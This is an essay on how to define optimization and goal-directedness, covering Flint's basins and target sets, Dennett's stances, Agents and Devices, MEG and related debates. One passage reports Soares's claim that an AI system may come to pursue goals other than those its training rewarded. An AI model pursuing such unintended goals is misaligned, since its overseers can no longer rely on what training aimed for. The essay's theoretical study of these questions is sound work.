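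A rock in a box is such a system. One commenter imagined the box in an otherwise empty universe and observed that nothing happens in response if we move the rock. Flint agreed that the target set is then as large as the basin, so the degree of optimization is zero. As with optimization power, we can express the degree in bits, here by taking the logarithm of the basin's size divided by the target set's size. If the rock stays wherever we put it among eight places in the box, the ratio is 8/8, which gives 0 bits. If the valley has eight places and the ball always ends up in the lowest, the ratio is 8/1, which gives 3 bits.

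The earlier proof gave the rock a perfect score by ranking the place where it happened to be highest. We can still propose that place as a target, but the rock reaches it from only one starting point, so the basin and the target each have one member and the score remains zero. The observer can choose the target after the fact, without a penalty for describing it, and still can't make the rock pass the test.

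The burst pipe passes, scoring 2 bits because all four kinds of floor end up flooded. But closing the stopcock stops the flooding, so by this definition the pipe is an optimizing system with poor robustness, like the ball. A capped bottle of water fails because the cap doesn't bring back water that we put outside the bottle.

Flint also considered a utility function proportional to entropy, which would make every physical system an optimizer because entropy tends to rise. He answers that this function is almost flat, because nearly all states in the basin are close to maximum entropy. If such states were 99.9 per cent of all states, the universe would score about 0.0014 bits for reaching them. The true share is far closer to 100 per cent, so the score would be even lower. Flint says the universe is either not an optimizing system or an extremely weak one.

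### Small compared with what?

This answer depends on how we count states. One commenter asked about a metal bar that is hot at one end. If we count possible temperature profiles along the bar, very few are uniform, and the bar reaches a uniform temperature from almost any of the others. If we count arrangements of atoms instead, nearly all already have a practically uniform temperature. The bar therefore scores high on the first count and very low on the second.

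Counting complete physical states creates a deeper problem. In classical physics, two different complete states of an isolated system never evolve into the same state, and by Liouville's theorem the volume of a set of states stays constant as the system evolves. So if the system includes every atom, no basin can shrink into a smaller target set, and even the builders in their chamber score zero. Information about where the ball started seems to disappear only because we ignore the ground and the air, whose molecular motions preserve a trace of it.

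A commenter made a similar point about a mushroom growing in a sealed container. Entropy rises as it grows, so there are more ways to arrange the atoms into the final mushroom and its surroundings than into the original spores and soil. Flint argues that grown trees occupy a tiny share of all possible arrangements, most of which are gas. That is true, but his definition compares the target set with the basin, which contains only arrangements that already include a living tree or seed.

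Flint sensibly wants to analyse whole physical systems, so that he doesn't study an inert part that something outside it optimizes. But the convergence that interests him appears only in a coarser description, such as one that gives the ball's position and leaves out the molecules. We therefore have to fix that description before calculating the ratio. Otherwise we can produce almost any score by adding variables, just as Armstrong's printing agent scored more bits when its printer could handle more digits.

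Whether a billiard table is an optimizing system depends on how we define its states. Friction always brings the balls to rest, even after a nudge. If a state consists of the balls' positions and speeds, the states in which nothing moves are a tiny fraction of all possible states, and the table is an optimizing system for stillness. Flint's verdict that the table is not an optimizing system is correct only if a state consists of positions alone.

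A researcher at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, whose remarks a colleague posted in the comments, found another target for the table. Without friction or energy loss in collisions, the balls would almost always keep moving until they had all fallen into the pockets. We could therefore treat the pockets as the target and friction as a perturbation that keeps the balls from reaching it. The researcher also noted that a satellite without rockets tends to end up as scorched junk on the ground, because drag gradually lowers its orbit. If we add rockets that correct the orbit, the orbit becomes the target and drag becomes the perturbation.

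Each of these redescriptions makes a claim that could be false, so they don't bring back the full tautology. Satellites do come down, and a system that scattered its starting states wouldn't count as optimizing under any of these descriptions. But they show that an observer has to specify what belongs to the system, and what counts as a state, before applying the definition.

Even then, a system may count as optimizing only for a time. Dovetail points out in *Defining optimization* that in an ergodic system (roughly, one that eventually passes through all the states open to it) trajectories eventually spread out, so optimization can only be temporary. Flint similarly accepts that a sealed chamber will run out of power, and that long afterwards the house and its builders will have decayed into gas. He suggests either assuming an outside source of power or asking whether, up to some time *T*,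 the system tends toward its target set. A time limit seems harmless as long as we don't pick it to suit the result.

### A direction without a destination

Someone who wants to travel as fast as possible will try to go faster whatever speed they reach, so there is no set of states in which they are content to stay. A commenter raised this case, and Flint conceded that a target set can't represent a goal that has a direction but no endpoint. His own example of a person working to make money has the same difficulty, because he takes the target to be a high bank balance and notes that there is no upper limit.

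A related problem is what it means to tend towards a target set. Either the system has to reach the set, or we need some way to tell whether it is getting closer. But a measure of closeness ranks all the states, so the same commenter doubted that singling out some of them as the target adds anything.

We could perhaps keep the ordering and apply Flint's requirement at each level. For any speed *v*, let the target set be all states in which the traveller is moving at *v* or faster. A traveller who wants speed will reach these sets one after another and return to each after somebody applies the brakes. A constant utility function still fails, because it has only one level, which contains every state. Entropy still scores very low, because even its high levels contain nearly every state. This is close to what Flint was looking for in the discussion, a way to use orderings that measures how tightly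 a system's behaviour is confined. It also fits the weak definition better than a single target set does, since it only requires the system to keep making things better.

### Which disturbances count?

The commenter with the rock had another objection. Flicking a switch is a tiny perturbation, yet it can turn a powerful optimizing system into one that does nothing. We might answer that switching off a machine is really a large perturbation, because it disables the part that does the optimizing. But then we have to know which part that is before we can apply the definition, which makes it circular. (The commenter preferred to define optimization by the computation inside a system, an idea that a later section discusses.)

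We can avoid the circularity by listing perturbations instead of ranking them by size. Flint largely does this when he says that a self-driving car could recover if we moved it to another place on the road, but not if we changed the memory that holds its code. But such lists don't always show which system is more robust. The ball with the robot can get past a wall that would stop the ball alone, but a reversed sign in the robot's code can keep the ball from the bottom of the valley, and the ball alone has no code to corrupt. Since neither system withstands everything the other does, we can call one more robust overall only after deciding which perturbations matter, perhaps by asking which are likely to happen in a real valley. We are then choosing a baseline again, though we can do so before looking at the results.

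The robot is also interesting because reversing the sign gives it a new target and leaves its abilities intact. In an older discussion on LessWrong, one contributor argued that water flowing downhill is not an optimization process because it lacks this property. We can redirect natural selection by changing the environment, and a rational person by changing their tastes, and each then works toward a new target by the same mechanism, but it is hard to see how to change what "downhill" means for water. The contributor allowed an exception for iron balls rolling on a table with adjustable magnets underneath. Another contributor replied that water will descend whatever surface we build, so we can give it any target we like.

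The disagreement is partly about how much we have to change. Digging a new valley takes far more work than altering a few memory cells, which is why Flint asks for a microscopic change. This requirement separates the robot and Stockfish from the ball fairly well, but it isn't sufficient by itself. For example, a chute might fork above two bins, with a light flap at the fork. Balls roll into the left bin from anywhere higher up, and moving the flap by a few millimetres sends them all into the right one. The chute is easy to retarget but hardly more of an optimizer than the valley. Unlike the robot, it can't deal with many kinds of obstacle, so retargetability is useful alongside robustness but can't replace it.

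### Attractors, learning and instant solutions

Kosoy reviewed Flint's essay and argued that its definition wasn't especially new. In dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how states change over time, an attractor is a set of states towards which a system tends from many starting conditions. Flint acknowledges the connection between attractors and the definition. Kosoy added that the phrase "despite perturbations" is redundant, because a system that we push to another point in the attractor's basin (the starting conditions that lead to it) will still tend towards the attractor.

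That is right for a single push if the state includes everything the push can change, so we can find out how robust a system is by mapping its basin, as with the square-root program. The phrase does add something when the pushes are repeated. If we set the program's estimate back to 1 after every step, it never gets beyond 1.004, even though each push leaves it inside the basin. A system under constant disturbance has to correct itself faster than the disturbances arrive.

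Kosoy's more serious complaint is that the definition leaves out learning. In Kosoy's view, an agent can steer a whole class of possible worlds towards an outcome without knowing beforehand which one it is in. A definition that ignores this also covers bacteria spreading an infection and runaway climate change, which call for very different remedies from a dangerous AI. Flint had already made a similar concession. A commenter had raised an example, credited to Ramana Kumar, of a large black hole at the centre of a galaxy drawing in the matter around it. Flint agreed that this is an optimizing system and that his definition is therefore not yet a good account of agency.

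This counts against the definition only if it was supposed to pick out agents. In Flint's terms, Kosoy wants a basin that contains many different worlds, such as valleys with walls in different places. But Flint's definition doesn't make that kind of breadth more important than any other, so it can't explain why learning matters.

Wentworth objected that the definition requires a process that takes time. A program could maximize a function by deriving a formula for its slope and solving algebraically for the point where the slope is zero. It would produce the answer in one pass, with no earlier attempts to improve on. Most people would call this optimization, even though there is no basin and nothing converges.

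Flint replied that such methods are rarer than they seem. Even the quadratic formula contains a square root, which computers usually find by repeated correction. Wentworth answered that the correction then belongs to a smaller problem inside the original one, so the part that converges may have a different objective from the whole program. Flint accepted that truly one-pass methods exist and that his definition leaves them out. If we flip a bit during Gaussian elimination, a standard way to solve linear equations, the error persists and can grow, whereas a method that repeatedly corrects its estimate would remove it. Flint said he was mainly interested in processes that keep driving the world towards a target, even if "optimizing system" isn't the perfect name for them.

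One commenter proposed saying that the algebraic program "maximizes" and keeping "optimize" for step-by-step improvement. This seems the right way to separate the two terms, though it means that a definition based on disturbance covers only part of what people call optimization.

### The ball again

The ball passes every version of this criterion so far. Dovetail accepts this result and notes in *Defining optimization* that most attempted definitions would count any trajectory that starts in a basin of attraction. Kelso (2016), writing about how patterns form in brains and behaviour, emphasizes that self-organizing systems produce their patterns without any agent or program inside them. They can look directed towards an end, but Kelso says that they contain no purpose or intention. That is a good reason not to say that the ball wants to reach the bottom, but it is a reason to deny that the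 ball optimizes only if optimizing requires a purpose. In that case, we would need an independent way to detect purposes.

People have tried to identify goals in behaviour since the early days of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. In 1943 Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow called behaviour purposeful if one can interpret it as directed to a goal. They defined a goal as a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event. They connected purpose with negative feedback, in which a machine uses its remaining distance from the goal to correct its next action. Their examples of machines without a purpose included a roulette wheel and a clock.

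In this account, only active behaviour can be purposeful, and behaviour is active only if the object itself supplies the energy. A ball that rolls or flies through the air gets its energy from elsewhere, so its behaviour is passive and is excluded before goals are considered. But the account also classes a bird's soaring flight as passive, because the energy the bird controls remains outside it. A bird that steers from one current of warm air to the next to get home seems as purposeful as one that flaps its wings, so the source of the energy is probably the wrong criterion for purpose.

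The words "may interpret" also allow the original objection, since an observer can interpret almost anything as directed toward a goal. Requiring feedback rules out some of these interpretations, because the behaviour must depend on the remaining distance to the goal the observer names.

A different objection concerned goals that don't exist. The philosopher Israel Scheffler discussed a cat waiting in front of a mousehole with no mouse behind it. The cat seems to be after a mouse, but it can't reach any relation to a mouse that doesn't exist. Flint's target set avoids part of the problem because it consists of possible states, not an object that has to be there. Yet a closed system of a cat and an empty hole doesn't tend towards a state in which the cat has caught a mouse, so under his definition it still isn't an optimizing system for that target.

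Shah's comment on Flint's essay suggests a solution. Shah says that an object solves a task if adding it to the task's environment turns the whole into an optimizing system for the right target set. The cat then solves the task of catching mice in kitchens that have them, even if tonight's kitchen has none. As Shah noticed, this definition is too broad. Under it, an accounting program also solves the task of keeping correct accounts when we add it to an office with an accountant. Shah tentatively suggested requiring that the result still occur however the human's actions change.

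Scheffler also pointed out that one piece of behaviour can fit many goals. The mopper reliably produces both a dry floor and a wet mop. We can often tell which result is the goal by disturbing the process. If we give the mopper a mop that dries itself, the floor still ends up dry but the mop doesn't end up wet. A mopper who wanted a wet mop would then put it in the bucket, but this one hangs it up. The method works only where we can get one result without the other, but there it is better than watching the mopper undisturbed, however long we watch.

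Later accounts, including those of the biologist Gerd Sommerhoff in 1950 and the philosopher Ernest Nagel in 1977, put more weight on the variety of circumstances in which a system would reach its end state. Philosophers of biology still use two terms from this tradition. A system is persistent if it reaches its end state despite disturbances, and plastic if it can get there by different routes and from different starting points. These conditions are almost the same as Flint's.

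Nagel added a condition to exclude cases like the ball. The variables that jointly produce the result must be independent, meaning that the laws of nature would allow any combination of their values at a given moment. In a cold room, the heater could be on or off, and a thermostat controls which it is. The ball's position on the slope determines the force that pulls it down, so the force is not a separate variable that could have had a different value.

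Nagel's condition gives a reason to exclude the ball in the valley, which robustness alone doesn't. It also fits Flint's robot, which could have gone anywhere when its ball got stuck behind the wall. But if the shape of the valley can vary, the same position is compatible with many different forces. So we have to decide which variables describe the system before we can apply Nagel's condition, just as we do with Flint's ratio.

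### Wanting in the behaviourist sense

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, uses the same criterion to define what it means for a machine to want something. A machine wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings it about from many different starting points and despite many different obstacles. Soares makes no claim about what goes on inside the machine or whether it feels anything. In an example he adapts from Yudkowsky, nobody would say an ordinary blender wants to blend apples. But if a blender spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, we might start to talk about its goals.

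Soares set out to explain why AI systems that did badly at long projects also seemed to want very little. He argues that these are more or less the same fact. A long project in a complicated world keeps running into surprises, and a system can finish it only by returning to the same target after each one instead of pursuing something new.

He says the connection feels almost tautological. If wanting means reaching a target despite obstacles, then a system that completes a difficult project despite obstacles wants to complete it, by definition. This near-tautology is harmless here because the definition still excludes ordinary blenders and many other things. A commenter elsewhere drew a similar contrast between AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, and a language model before any further training. AlphaGo plays to win from whatever position it faces, while the language model goes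 in an entirely different direction when given a different prompt.

The definition doesn't imply that a system will pursue the same target from one project to the next. A builder who will put up any house a client orders is very persistent during the job, but builds something else next year. Soares also claims, with what he admits is less argument, that an AI system may come to pursue targets other than the ones its training rewarded. He compares this with people, whose wants led to reproduction quite reliably until birth control let them satisfy those wants without having children. An observer who had watched only the generations before that disturbance could have mistaken reproduction for what people were pursuing.

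## Being easier to predict from a goal than from its parts

Anyone who assumed that people were pursuing reproduction would have predicted little demand for birth control. That prediction failed, so the assumed goal was wrong. Under one criterion, which relies only on this kind of test, a system optimizes, for a given observer, to the extent that assuming a goal improves the observer's predictions.

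LessWrong's current page on optimization starts from this idea. It calls optimization "a viewpoint we take on a process", which is worth taking when assuming the process has a target makes it easy to predict something about the outcome. For example, it is much easier to predict that Stockfish or Magnus Carlsen, a former world champion, will beat you than to predict their next move. If you think Carlsen is the better player, you have to accept that you can't predict all his moves, since otherwise you could play as well as he does.

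A ball on a rugged mountain is the opposite case. The best way to predict how far it will roll is to follow it down the steepest slope, allowing for momentum, until it gets stuck in a pit. Assuming it is heading for the foot of the mountain would mislead you, because a ball doesn't steer around pits. We could in principle know Stockfish in more detail than the ball, whose path depends on physical noise. Stockfish is still more of an optimizer on this view, because we learn more by thinking about where its moves lead.

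This wording is recent. The older definition, in terms of better solutions, appears in copies of the LessWrong page last edited in September 2020 and December 2024. The later copy lists a post from 18 March 2026, so the old definition seems to have lasted at least until then.

Alongside the observer's criterion, the new page describes an optimization process as searching for actions and plans that it predicts will hit an improbable target. That is a claim about how the system works, and it doesn't fit natural selection, which makes no predictions, though the page still counts it as an optimizer. The observer's criterion fits natural selection better. If a drought leaves only large, hard seeds on an island, a biologist can predict that the finches' beaks will get thicker over the generations without knowing which genes will be responsible.

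### Better than which prediction?

A goal has to predict what happens better than the best goal-free description the observer could use, not just better than chance. If you assume that the rock in its box wants to stay where it is, you will predict its position perfectly, but you would do equally well by assuming that nothing moves it. Assuming that pipes want floods predicts that the next burst pipe will flood the kitchen, but so does knowing that water runs out of holes, which also predicts where the puddle will start.

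This comparison also improves on optimization power, which gave Filan's liver and the mopper about the same score. If we assume that the liver is trying to increase its owner's bank balance, we can predict hardly anything about how it will respond to a glass of wine. We can predict far more from its chemistry. But if we assume that the mopper wants a dry floor, we can predict what the mopper will do about a leak, a spill or an open window better than we could from anything most of us know about muscles and nerves.

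The ball in a smooth valley is a borderline case. We can predict that it will end up at the bottom from either its supposed goal or the laws of motion, but we need the laws to predict when. If the valley has a few pits, predictions from the goal are sometimes wrong because the ball can get stuck in one.

### Dennett's stances

The criterion goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished several strategies for predicting what something will do. In the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what we know about how the thing is built. In the design stance, we assume it will work as its designer intended, as most people do when they set an alarm clock. In the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and predict that it will act on them.

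*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. A falling stone follows a parabola. If we say that it wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it takes that path, so Newtonian physics is simpler. A thermostat is borderline, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple. A game-playing computer's goal is much simpler to describe than its mechanism. The paper's own example is one of the networks in AlphaGo, which plays Go well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description would consist mostly of a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is very short.

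Dennett's essay "Real Patterns" (1991) offers a reason to think goals are more than convenient fictions. It argues that a pattern in some data is real if there is a description of the data shorter than a list of every item, whether or not anyone has found that description. By this standard, the pattern in Stockfish's games would be real even if nobody had noticed that Stockfish tends to win.

Demski offers a different version of the idea, which starts from what it is like to trust someone who knows better. In Demski's *Meaning and Agency* (2023), an observer endorses a process if they would adopt its conclusions on learning them. For beliefs, write *P* for the observer's probabilities and *Q* for those of the process. The observer endorses the process about an event *X* if, for any number *q*,

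*P*(*X* | *Q*(*X*) = *q*) = *q*.

Suppose a household thinks a pipe has a 50 per cent chance of lasting the night, and a plumber who has looked under the sink puts the chance at 90 per cent. If the household would adopt the plumber's figure on hearing it, the household endorses the plumber's judgement. The plumber would not switch to 50 per cent on hearing the household's opinion, so endorsement need not be mutual. One commenter on the post found it easier to picture two sets of probabilities that agree. The reply was that the asymmetry matters, because people who could endorse only their own opinions could never improve them.

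Demski treats optimization as a kind of "Vingean agency", after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who noticed how hard it is to write about minds smarter than your own. Endorsement suits such cases because you can trust a choice you couldn't have made yourself. If you want to win a chess game and Carlsen tells you what he would play, you should play it, even if you could never have found the move. Endorsement also avoids the difficulty about the driver to the airport, since you don't have to forget that Carlsen is a good player. And it barely counts a burst pipe as an optimizer, since someone who wanted to flood a kitchen would gain little by deferring to it. But people sometimes trust the wrong expert, so an observer still needs some way to check whether the trust is justified.

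### Testing the goal on new choices

An observer must know a system's goal before using it to predict what the system will do. The observer can avoid the old circularity by inferring the goal from some of the system's behaviour and testing whether it predicts the rest.

Suppose a cleaning robot goes to one of four rooms each evening. After watching it for a while, the observer guesses that it heads for the wettest floor. For each new evening, the observer gives the wettest room a probability of 0.9 and divides the remaining 0.1 equally among the other three. Someone who knows nothing about the robot gives each room 0.25. Each time the robot goes to the wettest room, the observer gains

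log₂(0.9/0.25) ≈ 1.85 bits.

Over ten new evenings, that adds up to 18.5 bits, so predicting from the goal gave the robot's choices about 366,000 times the probability that guessing did.

If the robot goes to another room, the observer loses 2.9 bits, because predicting from the goal gave that room a probability of only 0.033. If this happens on one evening in ten, the total falls to 13.7 bits. With these probabilities, predicting from the goal is better than guessing only if the prediction is right more than about 61 per cent of the time.

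Now take the after-the-fact goal of making exactly these ten choices in this order. It gives each of the ten a probability of 1 and so appears to gain 20 bits, more than the real prediction did. But it doesn't cover the eleventh evening, when the observer has to go back to 0.25 for each room and gains nothing. The same is true of Yudkowsky's imaginary mind that wanted one particular string of 30 coin flips. Knowing what it wanted doesn't help anyone predict the thirty-first flip. (A simplicity penalty would also cancel the 20 bits.)

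Ten successes don't show that the goal is better than every other explanation. If the kitchen always has the wettest floor, a robot that goes there out of habit will make the same choices as one pursuing the goal. We can tell them apart by moving the leak to the hall. An observer who believes in habit might still give the kitchen a probability of 0.9 and the hall 0.033. If the robot then follows the leak, the goal gains 4.75 bits over habit in a single evening. The disturbances from the previous section are useful here too, because they create situations where a goal and a habit would lead to different choices.

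### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's comparison into a calculation. They describe a system either as a device, meaning a rule that maps inputs to outputs, or as an agent that pursues some goal. Write *M*_d for the probability that the device descriptions, averaged by their prior weights, give to the observed behaviour, and *M*_g for the corresponding probability from the agent descriptions. If the two kinds of description start out equally probable, Bayes' rule gives

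*P*(agent | behaviour) = *M*_g / (*M*_d + *M*_g).

The test used a triangle that moves up, down, left or right on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's next move depends only on its last move and what is in the cell ahead, which makes 24 possible contexts. An agent has the goal of reaching one of the balloons and usually takes a best step towards it, but with some unknown probability takes another.

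Each description is scored on the probability it gives each move before the move happens, and its total score is the product of these probabilities. If the triangle has been in a context *n* times and made a particular move on *k* of them, the device description gives that move a probability of (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 4) the next time. That is 1/4 on the first visit, and 4/7 if the triangle made the same move on all three earlier visits.

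The table gives each description's score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the whole path. A lower score is better, and one unit is about 1.44 bits.

| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Taking 66 steps to reach the blue balloon | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turning whenever there is a wall ahead | 20.1 | 45.6 |
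| Changing to a different balloon on the way | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The direct path to the magenta balloon favours an agent by about 940 to 1. The path to the blue balloon took more than the 36 steps the triangle needed, but it also looks like an agent's because that balloon is hard to reach by accident.

Classifying the triangle that changes balloons as an agent depends on assuming that agents can change goals. An agent description with a fixed goal has a penalty of 92.1, so the triangle would count as a device if agents could never change their minds. Orseau and colleagues allow changes but give them a probability that falls as 1/(*t* + 1) with the number of steps *t*. This penalizes changes, so an extra goal has to improve the explanation by more than the penalty it adds. Without some penalty, an observer could explain any path by inventing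 a new goal for every step.

Two of the other results show less than they seem to. The triangle that follows walls is classed as a device rather than an agent partly because the only goals considered were the four balloons. Orseau and colleagues admit that it is tempting to say that it wants to avoid walls, but they didn't include that goal. The random path gets a 92 per cent probability of being a device, but both descriptions predict it worse than guessing evenly among the four moves, which would give a loss of only 138.6. The 92 per cent therefore means only that the device description predicted the path less badly than the agent description did.

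### The most random way to be that good

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) directly compare predicting a system's choices from a goal with guessing them. They measure how well the choices fit the hypothesis that the system is optimizing a utility function *U*. Because the system may not optimize *U* perfectly, they consider every level of expected utility it could achieve. For each level, they use the most random policy that achieves it, which adds as few other assumptions as possible.

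For a single choice *d* in a situation *s*, these policies have the form

π_β(*d* | *s*) ∝ exp(β · E[*U* | *d*, *s*]).

The number β is a measure of competence. At zero, the policy chooses at random, and as β grows, it settles on the best option. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, is the improvement over random guessing with the β that predicts best:

MEG_*U*(π) = max_β E_π[ln π_β(*d* | *s*) − ln(1/*n*)],

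where *n* is the number of options. If there are several choices, the improvements add up, and the policies also have to allow for the choices still to come.

In their example, a mouse has cheese to its left or right with equal probability, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. Cheese is worth 1 and no cheese −1. The best β is ln 2, which gives the right direction a probability of 0.8. The prediction scores −0.50 on average, compared with −0.69 for guessing, so MEG is 0.19, or 0.28 bits. A mouse that always finds the cheese has an MEG of 0.69, or exactly one bit, the maximum for a choice between two options.

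MEG meets several of the requirements from earlier sections. Multiplying all utilities by ten, or adding a constant, doesn't change the score, and a system scores zero for any goal its choices can't affect. But a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is equally unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could make the score negative when a system does worse than random behaviour.

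When the goal is unknown, "Measuring Goal-Directedness" looks for the utility function that gives the highest MEG. This brings back the danger of choosing an ordering after the fact, and the paper acknowledges that every measure of goal-directedness needs a way to exclude utility functions made to fit one policy. The paper does this by letting utility depend only on chosen features of the world that don't include the system's own actions. In the mouse's case, utility may depend only on whether the mouse gets the cheese, so there are three goals to consider: getting cheese, avoiding it, and not caring.

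A mouse that always turns left shows why this restriction matters. The mouse is perfectly predictable, but it gets the cheese only half the time, so it scores zero for any goal about cheese. If utility could also depend on which way the mouse turned, the goal "be on the left" would get the maximum score of 0.69. Someone therefore has to choose which features utility can depend on before calculating the score. MacDermott and colleagues observe that measuring how goal-directed a language model is with respect to its own text is uninformative for the same reason.

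They tested the measure on a grid of 4 by 10 squares, where the system has to reach the far corner without falling off a cliff, while the wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. With a goal region of one square, the best policy scored 37.8 for the goal it was given. With two squares it scored 21.4, with three 16.8, and with four 18.9. Apart from the small rise at the end, we should expect this pattern, because reaching a large target is weaker evidence of trying. When the program searched for the best-fitting goal itself, the scores stayed between 32 and 35. In every case the policy headed for the nearest part of the region, so a smaller target fitted its behaviour better.

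With one square, the search for a goal found a score of only 34.3 on average, less than the given goal's 37.8, because the search can settle on a goal that isn't the best. Its score is therefore only a lower bound.

The grid is also simple enough for the observer to calculate what a competent agent would do, as it was in *Agents and Devices*. Nobody can do this for chess, so neither test applies directly to Stockfish playing a full game. Both tests measure how well a goal predicts actions, while Yudkowsky's example is about predicting the result without being able to predict the actions. We can measure that kind of prediction by giving probabilities to results instead of moves. If an observer gives Stockfish a 99 per cent chance of beating an amateur, and someone who ignores its goal gives wins, draws and losses a one-third chance each, every win favours the observer's prediction by 1.57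 bits. The formal tests are more informative where they work, but they work best when the observer is at least as good at the task as the system.

### Checking for consistency instead

In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) ask whether a system's physical workings are consistent with having a goal, rather than comparing how well different descriptions predict the system. A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent sees only part of the state of the world. They check whether we can read a machine's states as beliefs about the hidden part, and whether the machine then acts optimally given those beliefs and a goal.

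Consistency is a good test of one proposed interpretation, but it can't replace comparing predictions from the goal with predictions from the parts. A decision problem with a single hidden state and the same reward for everything would seem to fit any machine, since there is nothing to learn and every action is optimal. An observer who can choose any decision problem therefore faces the same difficulty as with the constant utility function.

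Simon McGregor and Nathaniel Virgo have since worked on developing the theory further. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) is about attributing goals and beliefs to processes that involve chance. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (January 2025) takes a "coinductive" approach. Coinduction is a way to define processes that need never end, by specifying what they do next and what process remains afterwards. This makes it a natural tool for systems that keep responding to their surroundings indefinitely.

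### If you have the source code

Filan objects that a definition of this kind fails for anyone who has a program's source code, because they can calculate what the program will do without assuming a goal. The definition would seem to imply that the chess program Stockfish stops optimizing when its programmer looks at its code.

In practice, the programmer needs to know Stockfish's goal as much as anyone else does. To predict Stockfish's next move from the code, you have to run the code, which means letting Stockfish choose the move. To predict who will win, you also need the opponent's moves, which aren't in Stockfish's code. If the programmer has one second to predict the result before the game starts, the best information available is "Stockfish will try to win, and it is very good."

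Predicting from a goal has a limited advantage for an observer with unlimited time and both players' code. In *Agents and Devices*, a device description can contain a program that turns any goal into behaviour. If computing time isn't counted, describing a system as an agent can therefore never shorten the description by more than the length of that program. Orseau and colleagues suggest counting time as well, but if it is counted for devices and not for agents' planning, everything may start to look like an agent. They propose a heavier penalty for complicated goals to compensate.

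The best response is to specify the observer's resources along with the baseline. Stockfish then counts as an optimizer relative to any observer who has only a second to predict the result, even one who has the code, but knowing its goal doesn't help an observer who can compute the whole game. These claims are consistent, and even the second observer could notice that a short description covers the results of thousands of games, which makes the pattern real in Dennett's sense.

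Filan's objection does succeed in another way. He wanted a definition that would let programmers tell from a program's code, before running it, whether it optimizes. A criterion that depends on predicting behaviour can't do that.

### Bubbles

In the discussion of Filan's post, one commenter argued that optimizers exist only in the minds of people who anthropomorphize things. The commenter compared bacteria with the bubbles in a pot of boiling water. A bacterium moves towards sugar, grows, divides and eventually dies, while bubbles form, rise towards lower pressure, grow, split, sometimes merge, and disappear at the surface. The commenter said we don't think of the bubbles as agents because we know how they work and can make more whenever we like. If we understood a worm as well as we understand bubbles, its wriggling might seem no more purposeful than their movement.

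Filan replied with a counterexample. He can completely understand a program that runs the UCB algorithm, and make as many copies of it as he likes, and it still seems to him to be optimizing. UCB (short for "upper confidence bound") chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, such as slot machines. In a common version, it adds a bonus of √(2 ln *N*/*m*) to each option's average payoff so far, where *N* is the number of choices made so far and *m* is the number of times it has tried that option. Then it picks the option with the highest total.

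Suppose the program has tried one machine 100 times, with an average payoff of 0.6, and another 10 times, with an average of 0.5. The bonuses are 0.31 and 0.97, so the totals are 0.91 and 1.47, and the program plays the second machine. An observer who knew only that the program's goal was to make money would probably have named the first machine, so the rule predicts the next choice better. But the machine the program will play most over the next million rounds is easier to predict from the goal. "The one that pays best" is a quick and reliable answer, while applying the rule a million times is slow and requires every payoff along the way.

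Whether a goal helps therefore depends on what the observer wants to predict, as well as on what the observer knows. That answers the commenter only in part, because the goal could still be useful because of the observer's ignorance. But ignorance alone isn't enough to make a goal useful. Suppose an observer who knows nothing about buoyancy thinks that bubbles want to reach the surface, and we hold a shallow glass dish upside down in their way. The observer predicts that the bubbles will dip under the rim and continue upwards, but they collect beneath the glass and stay there until the dish is full.

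### Bad players

Someone who is bad at pursuing a goal can be hard to predict from it. A beginner at chess wants to win but loses nearly every game, so predicting the result from the goal would usually be wrong. The goal still often predicts individual moves. For example, most beginners will take a queen if it is offered for nothing.

MEG allows for such cases because it covers every level of competence, but less competent agents give weaker evidence of a goal in each trial. If a mouse always goes to the cheese, we need to watch 10 trials for the goal to predict its choices 10 bits better than guessing. We need about 36 trials if the mouse is right 80 per cent of the time, and about 1,400 if it is right 55 per cent of the time. A mouse that chooses completely at random never shows any sign of a goal.

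A few mistakes can lower a policy's score a lot when each one loses a lot of utility. On the grid with the cliff, a policy that moved perfectly except for about one random move in ten scored only 2.4 for the goal it was given, compared with 26.1 for the best-fitting goal. The first score is probably low because a random step near the cliff loses so much utility that MEG compares the policy with much clumsier ones.

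Consistent mistakes are harder to distinguish from a different goal. Suppose the mopper always turns the stopcock the wrong way during a leak. This looks like sabotage in the household's numbers, and as Armstrong and Mindermann showed, we can't tell which it is from simplicity alone. But if we explain which way the stopcock turns, a mopper who wanted a dry floor will turn it the other way next time, and a saboteur won't. Assuming a goal predicts well here only if we also consider what the mopper believes, which is why Dennett's strategy includes both.

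### Relative to an observer, but not arbitrary

In *Agents and Devices*, whether a system counts as an agent explicitly depends on the observer's background knowledge and biases. In *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, the LessWrong user jbkjr (2021) goes further and holds that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent. One commenter agreed, but only because they thought the same was true of every question about what something is. The person who started the thread *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?* also asked whether the distinction depends on the observer, and was told that this is still an open research question.

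Suppose one observer of the cleaning robot has its floor plan and knows that it repeats a fixed route, while another thinks that it looks for wet floors. They may reasonably disagree about how much a goal helps to predict the robot, because they are comparing the goal with different alternatives. But what the robot does tomorrow doesn't depend on what either of them thinks. If the leak moves and the robot keeps to its route, the second observer loses bits. An ordering chosen after the fact can't lose bits this way, because it makes no predictions.

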